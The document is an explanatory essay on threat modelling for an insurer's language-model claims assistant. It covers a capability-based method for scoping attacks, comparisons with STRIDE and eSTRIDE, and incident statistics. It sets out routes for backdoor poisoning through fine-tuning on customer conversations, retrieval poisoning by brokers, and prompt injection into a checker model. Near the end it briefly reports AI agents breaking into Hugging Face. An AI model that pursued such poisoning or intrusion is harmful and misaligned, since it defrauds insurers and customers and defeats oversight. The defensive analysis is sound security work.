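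The comparison itself is simple. Let F be the footprint, a set of pairs (a, c), each meaning that an attacker has capability c over asset a. Let R be the set of pairs that an attack requires. The attack is in scope, meaning possible according to the model, if

for every (a, c) in R, there is a pair (a, c′) in F where c′ equals or implies c

The insurer has to add only a new R when somebody publishes a new attack, and update only F when it changes its service. The Intel researchers have written a program that automates the comparison, and in 2025 they were still building the catalogue.

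The published procedure checks each requirement against every capability in F, but the researchers also want defenders to distinguish between attackers with different levels of access. The insurer should therefore keep a separate footprint for each type of attacker. Combining a broker's ability to plant documents and an engineer's ability to read logs in one footprint could cause the procedure to flag an attack that neither could carry out alone. If the insurer thinks the two might work together, it can add a footprint for that pair.

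The last step is to choose defences, which don't have to be where the weakness is. In the researchers' example, a self-driving car maker that can't easily retrain a suspect vision model can check the model's output against a laser sensor. The insurer's equivalent is the rule that sends large claims to staff.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tried their method on Enterprise RAG, an open design for assistants that search a company's documents. They concluded that the retrieval store was well protected but that clever prompts might get past the filter around the model. They report no tests of this, and anyone who knew about prompt injection would have expected the conclusion. In the case study, they also describe most capabilities as read, write or execute access instead of using their own nine. A team writing its first footprint could do the same, as long as it keeps "contribute" separate from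 "write".

### Implied capabilities

The insurer only has to record the strongest capability an attacker has over an asset, because the weaker ones follow from it under the scheme.

| If an attacker can | The scheme assumes they can also |
|---|---|
| Make arbitrary changes | Inspect fully, partially or indirectly; make limited changes; influence; contribute; withhold, by deleting |
| Inspect | Partially inspect; indirectly inspect |
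| Make limited changes | Partially inspect; indirectly inspect; influence; contribute |
| Partially inspect | Indirectly inspect |
| Influence | Indirectly inspect |
| Contribute | Influence and indirectly inspect, but only their own data |

For example, a log administrator who can change any entry can also add entries, and so meets the first requirement for a backdoor if the insurer reuses its logs. The attack is still possible, though the technique may have to change because altering someone else's conversation differs from writing one's own.

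These implications apply to the footprint but not to the catalogue, so the catalogue must list minimum requirements. If the insurer had learned about backdoors from a case where someone altered examples in a public dataset, it might have recorded the requirement as "make limited changes" to the training data. A customer who can only contribute conversations wouldn't meet that requirement, and the comparison would wrongly rule the customer out. If the catalogue lists the minimum instead, the comparison includes both the customer and the administrator.

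### How capabilities travel

An attacker who has a capability over part of an asset usually has a weaker one over the whole. In one of the Intel examples, a dataset combines data from an attacker with data from a trusted source, and staff inspect it by hand. The attacker can change their own part only in ways that staff won't notice, and can't see the trusted part. The attacker can therefore only contribute to the dataset as a whole. A repair firm is in the same position with the insurer's ticket archive.

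Capabilities also pass from one asset to another that depends on it. Someone who can change training data can influence the model, and someone who can change the model's input can influence its output. Someone who can change test results can influence the hyperparameters. For a customer of the insurer, the chain is

own question → log → fine-tuning data → weights → other customers' replies

The customer writes the question freely, contributes to the log and the fine-tuning data, and through them influences the weights and other people's replies. A customer who sees the assistant's replies can also infer something about the weights, and through them something about the tickets. If the inventory records which assets are derived from which, the defender can trace both what a customer can influence and what a customer can learn.

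An attacker's capability can carry over from one part of a service to another without weakening. If one model's reply goes unchanged into another model, whoever controls the reply controls the second model's input. The insurer would have this problem if it used a second model to check the claims assistant's replies, since an attacker who could dictate a reply could use it to send instructions to the checker.

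The label "influence" means only that the route is indirect, so the insurer shouldn't read it as a measure of harm. In one of the *SilentCall* runs, examples added to the fine-tuning data produced a backdoor that worked almost every time, so an intruder who could change the weights at will could hardly have done better.

### The insurer's threat model

The table applies the method to three threats. The requirements for the backdoor come from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, and the rest follows from the insurer's arrangements.

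| Threat | Capabilities needed | How an attacker gets them | In scope? | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer plants a backdoor in the fine-tuned model | Contribute to fine-tuning data; make limited changes to inputs | Logs feed fine-tuning; customers write their own questions | Yes, for an ordinary account | Keep all customer-written text out of fine-tuning |
| A broker plants a false policy notice in the retrieval store | Contribute to the store; contribute to another person's input | Brokers upload documents; the search adds passages to the prompt | Yes, for customers whose searches can reach the upload | Let only staff add documents that customers' searches can reach |
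| The bought-in model already has a backdoor | Contribute to the developer's training data; make limited changes to inputs | Assumed, because the developer used public web pages; anyone can open an account | Yes, unless the insurer can justify ruling it out | Use a model with better-documented training data |

The attack in the first row is possible because the same customer has both permissions. Neither permission is a fault by itself, since customers have to be able to ask questions, and learning from good conversations is a reasonable way to improve the assistant.

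The result in this row depends on what the insurer counts as an input. The Intel researchers worked out the requirement for a filter that checks images in advertisements, where the advertiser supplies the whole image. The claims assistant's customer supplies only the question and can't see the system prompt or the retrieved passages. If the input is all three combined, the customer can, strictly speaking, only contribute to it, and being able to contribute doesn't imply being able to make limited changes. A program that compared the labels would then mark the attack as impossible.

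In another example, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues avoid the problem by treating a user who can write any query as able to change the input arbitrarily. The insurer can get the same result by listing the customer's question as a separate asset. It could also lower the requirement to "contribute", since a text trigger only requires adding a phrase. This change would also cover brokers, because a search could put a trigger from a broker's document into somebody else's conversation.

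Per-customer filtering would reduce the harm from the threat in the second row, and a review of uploads would make the attack harder. The threat would remain in scope, however, because a broker could still contribute to some customer's answers.

The hash check doesn't help with the third row, because the poison was in the training data from the start. Whoever planted the backdoor might not have been targeting a particular company, and could try the trigger on any service that runs the model.

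### What happens if the insurer stops or vets the reuse

If the engineers stop using logged conversations for fine-tuning, the arrow from the log to the fine-tuning data disappears. A customer can still type any phrase into a question, but the phrase no longer reaches the fine-tuning data through the log. If the log were customers' only route to that data, the backdoor would be out of scope for them.

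The inventory shows a second route. The original fine-tuning set consists of support tickets, and customers write tickets too. If the insurer keeps adding new tickets to the set, it has closed only one of the two routes, and the first row stays in scope. To close the second, it would have to leave out customers' tickets as well, or use only replies its own staff have written. Even then, staff replies may quote what a customer wrote.

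To undo the effect of conversations already used, the engineers would have to go back to a version from before the reuse began and fine-tune again. They could do this only if they kept the old weights or know which tickets they used.

Vetting the conversations wouldn't take the attack out of scope, because a customer whose text can get past the reviewer still contributes. It makes the attack harder. Suppose the engineers select a share s of all conversations for fine-tuning, reviewers remove a share r of the planted ones among them, and the attack needs n poisoned examples. On average, the attacker has to hold

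N = n / (s × (1 − r))

conversations. If the engineers select 5% and nobody vets them, an attack that needs 100 examples takes 2,000 conversations. If reviewers then catch 90% of the planted ones, it takes 20,000. If the attack needs 1,000 examples, near the upper end of the published thresholds, the same vetting raises the number to 200,000.

The formula assumes that the engineers are as likely to select a planted conversation as any other. But they pick the good ones, and a fraudster can write polite, clear conversations that look ideal for training. If the engineers selected half of the planted conversations, the 20,000 would fall to 2,000, the same as without vetting.

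### Ranking by harm and ease

All three threats are in scope, so the insurer has to decide which to deal with first. A common method is to score each threat from 1 to 5 for harm and for ease, then multiply the two scores. A harmful but difficult attack might get 4 × 2 = 8, the same as an easier but milder one at 2 × 4. Though numerical, these scores often reflect little more than the team's impressions. If one person on the team gives the difficult attack a 3 for ease, its total rises to 12.

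A more honest method is to estimate each threat's chance of occurring in a given year as a range, then multiply that range by the likely loss. The figures below are invented, but the insurer's might be similar.

| Threat | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from a customer | 0.1% to 5% | £200,000 | £200 to £10,000 |
| False notice from a broker | 1% to 10% | £50,000 | £500 to £5,000 |
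| Backdoor in the bought-in model | 0.01% to 1% | £1,000,000 | £100 to £10,000 |

The ranges overlap so much that the three threats could rank in any order. The figures in the loss column are firmer. If the assistant can approve claims of up to £5,000, a fraudster who makes 40 such claims before anyone notices costs the insurer £200,000. The loss is larger for the bought-in model because fine-tuning on clean tickets may not remove its backdoor, which could give a fraudster time to make 200 claims.

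The false notice needs more care because it would harm customers, who would give up valid claims, while the insurer would save money in the short run. If the insurer counted only its own losses, it would rank this threat last, although the threat might be the worst of the three for the people who rely on the service.

The likelihood of each attack is mostly guesswork. Experiments suggest how many poisoned examples an attacker needs to plant a backdoor, but not how many people will try. Incident records contain too few cases to help much.

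*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* tries to replace such guesses with a severity score learned from data. The score uses features of code, models and threat reports, and the researchers say they validated it against known software flaws and the costs of incidents. But 55 of the 93 threats they collected came from academic papers, so the collection partly reflects what researchers found interesting. They used ChatGPT-4o for much of the extraction, and the paper lists GPT-2, a language model, among convolutional networks, which are mostly used for images. A register of software flaws also doesn't cover risks like the insurer's decision to train on its customers' conversations.

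The UK code and the ETSI standard require operators to choose controls based on their cost and how much risk the organisation is willing to accept, but don't prescribe a formula. The insurer can do this without ranking the three threats. A control that would prevent one of them is worth having if it costs less than £100 a year, even on the lowest estimates. If it costs more than £10,000 a year, it isn't worth having for that threat alone, even on the highest. The decision depends on the estimates only when the cost is between those figures.

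Controls that work against several threats are easier to justify. Suppose a fraudster uses a backdoor to get the assistant to approve 40 claims. If staff check a random 10% of approved claims, the chance that they check none of the 40 is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. This holds whether the backdoor came from a customer or from the bought-in model, though staff still have to recognise the claims they check as fraudulent.

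The insurer can also replace some of the guesswork by fine-tuning a copy of the model on invented tickets that contain a harmless trigger, and counting how many of them it takes before the trigger works. The result would narrow the range for n in the insurer's own set-up, but the insurer would still have to guess how likely anyone is to attempt the attack.

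## Does starting from assets find the threats that matter?

The insurer's threat model began with its assets, but a team could also begin with a diagram of how data moves, a catalogue of known attacks or a list of likely attackers. Adam Shostack, a security consultant, argues that assets are usually the wrong place to start. In the most relevant experiments, at two vehicle companies, teams that marked assets on a data-flow diagram found more serious threats than teams that used an ordinary one. Those experiments were small, and the systems they examined did not involve language models.

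### Following the data

*Strategies for Threat Modeling*, a chapter of Shostack's 2014 book, describes three starting points: assets, attackers and software. STRIDE, a well-known method that starts from software, is named for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have). Another chapter, *STRIDE*, credits Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg with inventing the method.

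Analysts first draw a diagram of the people, programs and data stores in a system and the data that flows between them. They then check each element against a table that lists the threats for each type of element. A small diagram of the insurer's service would give them this much to consider.

| Type of element | At the insurer | Threats to consider | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Customers, brokers, repair firms | Spoofing, repudiation | 3 × 2 = 6 |
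| Process | Web server, embedding model, language model, fine-tuning program | All six | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| Data store | Retrieval store, log, ticket archive, weights | Tampering, disclosure, denial of service | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Data flow | Twelve connections between the others | Tampering, disclosure, denial of service | 12 × 3 = 36 |

That makes 78 combinations, or 82 if the analysts also consider repudiation for every data store, which the method leaves open. They would probably start with the customers and find that a thief could log in with someone else's password. Later they would reach the link to the customer's browser, where they might remember, when considering "information disclosure", that packet sizes leak information.

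They could easily miss the backdoor. Under "tampering" they would ask who can alter the log, and a customer who types an ordinary question doesn't alter anything. They might also miss the extraction of old tickets from the model, because no arrow on the diagram runs from the ticket archive to the customer. An analyst who knows how language models learn would notice both threats, but with little help from the method.

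### Starting from known attacks or likely attackers

A team that starts from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue would find the AI-specific attacks quickly. The techniques Intrinsec cites from the catalogue include prompt injection, poisoning retrieval stores, extracting system prompts and "cost harvesting", which means running up the victim's bill. Intrinsec also uses ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks, for the ordinary parts of an intrusion.

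A catalogue such as ATLAS is less useful for finding weaknesses that come from the insurer's own rules. For example, if staff must review claims above £5,000, a fraudster could split a £9,000 claim into two claims of £4,500 to avoid review. Splitting a claim requires no AI technique, so a team working through ATLAS would have no particular reason to think of it.

A team that starts from attackers would probably think of it, because the team would begin with someone who wants an undeserved payout. The team can also describe attackers by their position. Shostack (2014), in *Helpful Tools*, lists typical answers to the question "What's your threat model?", including someone with an administrator's access, someone with physical access to a machine, and the user's own internet provider. At the insurer, considering the internet provider as an attacker would lead the team to traffic analysis.

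This approach is weak because people imagine some attackers much more easily than others. A team thinking about fraudsters and rivals might overlook a broker with an infected computer, or a storage folder left open by mistake, which is dangerous even before anyone plans an attack.

Someone who starts from assets would presumably begin with the ticket archive and the fine-tuned weights, since the insurer would least like to lose those. That leads fairly directly to extraction and theft, but it may not lead to the password for the log server, which is valuable only for getting at what is on the server.

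### Shostack's objections

Shostack's simplest objection is that people use the word "asset" for different things. *Assets, Again*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, distinguishes things the defender wants to protect, things attackers want, and stepping stones to either. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* says that treating an element of the diagram, such as a web server, as an asset leads to "madness". Yet *Assets*, a section of Shostack's book, lists web servers among possible assets, after warning readers to consider the difficulties of the approach first. The published lists of AI assets also differ, ranging from four entries to about seventy.

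A 2014 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog points out that there is no agreed guidance on which assets to list, and so no clear test for when the list is finished. A diagram of the software can at least be checked against the software.

The more serious objection is that a finished list of assets doesn't reveal any threats. In *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?*, Shostack (2014) quotes his book's claim that "There's no direct line from assets to threats". A team that has listed "ticket archive" still needs a way to work out what could happen to it. Shostack says that, at best, the team can use the list to decide what to look for in a model of the software, so they might as well start by building that model.

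His example is a retail bank, where the obvious asset is money. Money moves between accounts only in the general ledger, the bank's central record, but nearly every system the bank runs can reach the ledger, including tax calculators that one would expect only to read it. Anyone who starts from the ledger and lists all these systems ends up with a model of the software. This takes more work than modeling the software directly, because business staff have to explain how the money moves.

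The insurer had much the same experience with its log. To record who could add to the log, the insurer had to trace the text back through its software to customers and brokers, which is a large part of drawing a data-flow diagram. The inventory did add the fact that the weights derive from the tickets. An arrow on a diagram shows that the tickets went into the fine-tuning program, but not that the weights may still contain traces of them.

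Shostack also warns that defenders list what they value. *The Asset Trap*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, discusses the break-in at US government bodies through SolarWinds software. A news report had speculated that the attackers were after nuclear secrets, vaccine data or weapon designs. Shostack guessed, while admitting that he didn't know, that they most wanted the keys that mail servers use to sign outgoing messages, which would let them forge convincing emails from officials. The example shows how a list of valuable documents can leave out something an attacker would find more useful, though a guess about attackers can be just as wrong.

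Gunnar Peterson, who reviewed the book, disagrees about where companies like the insurer should start. He thinks banks, healthcare companies and supply chains do better starting from assets, because more of the organisation can take part and threats are easier to connect to their effects on the business. Shostack accepts that assets help make this connection, but in his experience they come up after the team has found a problem in the software. He thinks the starting point depends on who is doing the work, and that people who know the software should start with it.

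At the insurer, the engineers would start from the diagram and the managers from the assets. The managers know that a leaked schedule would have to be reported, and the engineers know that the search ignores who is asking, so neither group would be likely to find that threat on its own.

### Do capabilities supply the missing step?

The Intel paper doesn't cite Shostack, but it contains an answer to his main objection. After listing the assets, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues record what an attacker could do to each one and compare this with what known attacks require. These steps lead from the asset to the threat.

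The answer is only partly convincing, because the steps also require a catalogue of attacks and a set of weaknesses, which the list of assets doesn't provide. Without the catalogue, defenders have nothing to compare. The researchers tell defenders to take the weaknesses mainly from their existing security analysis, though they expect the work to uncover some new ones. If the insurer's engineers have never noticed that the search ignores permissions, they won't learn it from the comparison. They still need STRIDE or something like it to find the fault, and can then use the Intel method to work out which attacks it makes possible.

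The researchers largely accept this. They call their approach complementary to catalogues such as ATLAS and recommend using both. A catalogue could list the assets each attack affects and the capabilities it requires, so that defenders could start from either the assets or the attacks.

The paper's main argument for starting from assets is that it saves work. If a service has P parts and there are A known attacks, checking every attack against every part takes A × P checks. With the Intel method, a team writes A + P descriptions, one for each attack and one for each part, and a program compares them. For 50 attacks and 10 parts, that is 60 descriptions instead of 500 checks. The saving is real only if the descriptions are good enough to replace a careful look at the service, and the paper doesn't measure whether they are.

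Neither of the paper's two case studies compares the method with another method. Besides the document-search system, the researchers examined a hypothetical agent that writes, compiles and debugs Rust programs. They describe an attack in which the agent adds an internal software package to a project without specifying the company's private registry. The build tool then looks in the public registry, where an attacker has published a malicious package with the same name.

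The researchers say that a traditional analysis would focus on where the code runs, while theirs shows the whole route. But they didn't give the same agent to a team using STRIDE or ATLAS. They also chose a known type of attack and worked out what it required, so the example shows that the method can describe this attack, but not that it would have discovered it.

The agent's list of assets includes access to the command line, access to files, and the credentials for private registries, none of which fits the eight types that the same paper calls fundamental. The designers' list of data, weights and settings was no longer enough once a model could act as well as answer.

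### Experiments with threat-modelling teams

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, an extension that uses assets to decide where to look for threats. An eSTRIDE team draws the same kind of diagram but marks the important assets on it and how much their confidentiality, integrity and availability matter. The team then follows each important asset from its source to its destination and skips threats that don't affect the properties marked as important.

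Suppose the insurer decides that the integrity of its fine-tuning data matters most. Its team would follow that data from the customer's question, through the web server and the log, to the fine-tuning program and the weights. The team would consider tampering at each step but could skip denial of service. Because the path begins with the customer, the team would be more likely to ask what happens if the customer's own text corrupts the data.

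The researchers tested both methods with experts at a truck manufacturer. A team of three used STRIDE, and a team of four, including a trainee, used eSTRIDE. Each team had three hours of training and then two three-hour sessions to analyse a system for updating a truck's software from a mobile phone.

| | STRIDE | eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 |
| High priority | 4 | 8 |
| Medium priority | 2 | 1 |
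| Low priority | 6 | 4 |
| Other reported threats, with too little detail to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |

The eSTRIDE team found all four high-priority threats that the STRIDE team found, and four more. It didn't find them any sooner, because it spent the first session preparing the diagram. The STRIDE team finished about an hour early and found six threats that the eSTRIDE team missed, all of medium or low priority.

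The doubling from four to eight comes from only one team for each method. If the 25 correct reports had been independent and the method had made no difference, the eSTRIDE team would still have had at least eight of the twelve high-priority ones about 16% of the time. Each team worked together, so the reports weren't independent and the real uncertainty is greater. The researchers had also devised eSTRIDE themselves, and the lead author graded the reports, although experts from the company checked the grades. The researchers suggest that team dynamics may explain some of the differences in how the teams worked.

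A later version of *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, added a company that develops and tests self-driving technology, bringing the total to 15 participants. Its participants were security novices. Across both companies, teams again found about the same number of threats with either method, but twice as many high-priority ones with eSTRIDE. Expertise had only a small effect. The truck manufacturer's teams appear to be the ones from 2019, so this version adds two new teams rather than four.

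These results favour using assets to direct attention, which is close to what Peterson recommends. They don't contradict Shostack, because both teams started by drawing the software. Testing his claim would need a third team that began with a list of assets and no diagram.

Larger experiments have not clearly shown a difference between methods. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 master's students analysed a home monitoring system. Some went through the diagram element by element, and others considered each interaction between elements. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many correct threats they found per hour or in the share of their reported threats that were correct. The results didn't show that the variants were equivalent either, which would have required ruling out all but a small difference. The experiment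 also didn't test starting from assets.

The advantage of eSTRIDE could shrink if the study were repeated, as an earlier result did. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment by Labunets and colleagues in which a method based on diagrams was more effective for identifying threats than one based on text. When researchers repeated the experiment, the two methods were statistically equivalent in the quality of the threats and security controls that people identified.

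Even a reliable advantage might not carry over to the insurer. On a truck, the engineers know what each component does with the data it receives. In a language-model service, the hard part is often knowing that a component can do something unexpected, such as follow an instruction in a broker's document. Examining the diagram in a better order helps only if someone on the team knows what to look for.

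### What the incidents suggest

Incident records provide a different test because they show what attackers have done. Intrinsec's survey groups 36 public cases (20 real incidents and 16 research demonstrations) by how the attack worked.

| How the attack worked | Real incidents |
|---|---|
| Compromised software, models or platforms from suppliers | 4 |
| Abuse of an agent's tools | 3 |
| Wasted or stolen computing time | 3 |
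| Instructions hidden in retrieved content | 2 |
| Assistants or connections with too many permissions | 2 |
| Leaks through logs and transcripts | 2 |
| Ordinary flaws in the software around the model | 2 |
| System prompt leakage | 1 |
| Copying a model through its outputs | 1 |

Intrinsec concludes that supply chains and tool abuse are the most important current risks. They are the two largest groups when research is counted alongside real incidents, with six cases each, but together they make up only a third of the total. They account for seven of the 20 real incidents, among which tool abuse ties with wasted or stolen computing time. Moving two cases to different groups could change the order.

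The sample is also a weak basis for general claims. Intrinsec, a security company, chose the public reports it considered most outstanding and relevant, so striking cases are more likely to appear than dull ones.

Academic papers don't provide a more neutral count. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works that propose attacks or defences, but counting them would mostly show what researchers like to study. The review mentions a real case in which a fault in open-source software used by ChatGPT exposed active users' names, email addresses and payment details. This supports Intrinsec's emphasis on suppliers' software, though it is only one more case.

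Regrouping Intrinsec's 20 real incidents shows that 14 involved suppliers, tools, computing time, permissions or ordinary software flaws. Ordinary access mistakes also exposed the chat databases and storage folders described earlier. This suggests that a team that thinks only about the model will miss many of the ways attackers get in.

This doesn't show that data and weights are less important as assets, because Intrinsec's groups describe the attacker's route rather than the attacker's goal. Someone may abuse an agent's tools to read customers' files, and the open databases were dangerous because they contained conversations. A list of data can correctly identify what is worth taking but omit the password that protects it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the targets included the scoring of an evaluation, which Intel's types cover, and stored secrets, which they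 don't.

The insurer can correct for this by giving credentials, tools and permissions their own entries in the inventory. The entry for a password should record which systems it opens, which programs use it and who can cancel it. The entry for a tool should record what the assistant can do with it and whether a person has to approve the action. If the assistant can approve claims of up to £5,000, that authority needs an entry too. A fraudster would probably want it more than the weights or the ticket archive, and someone listing files could easily miss it.
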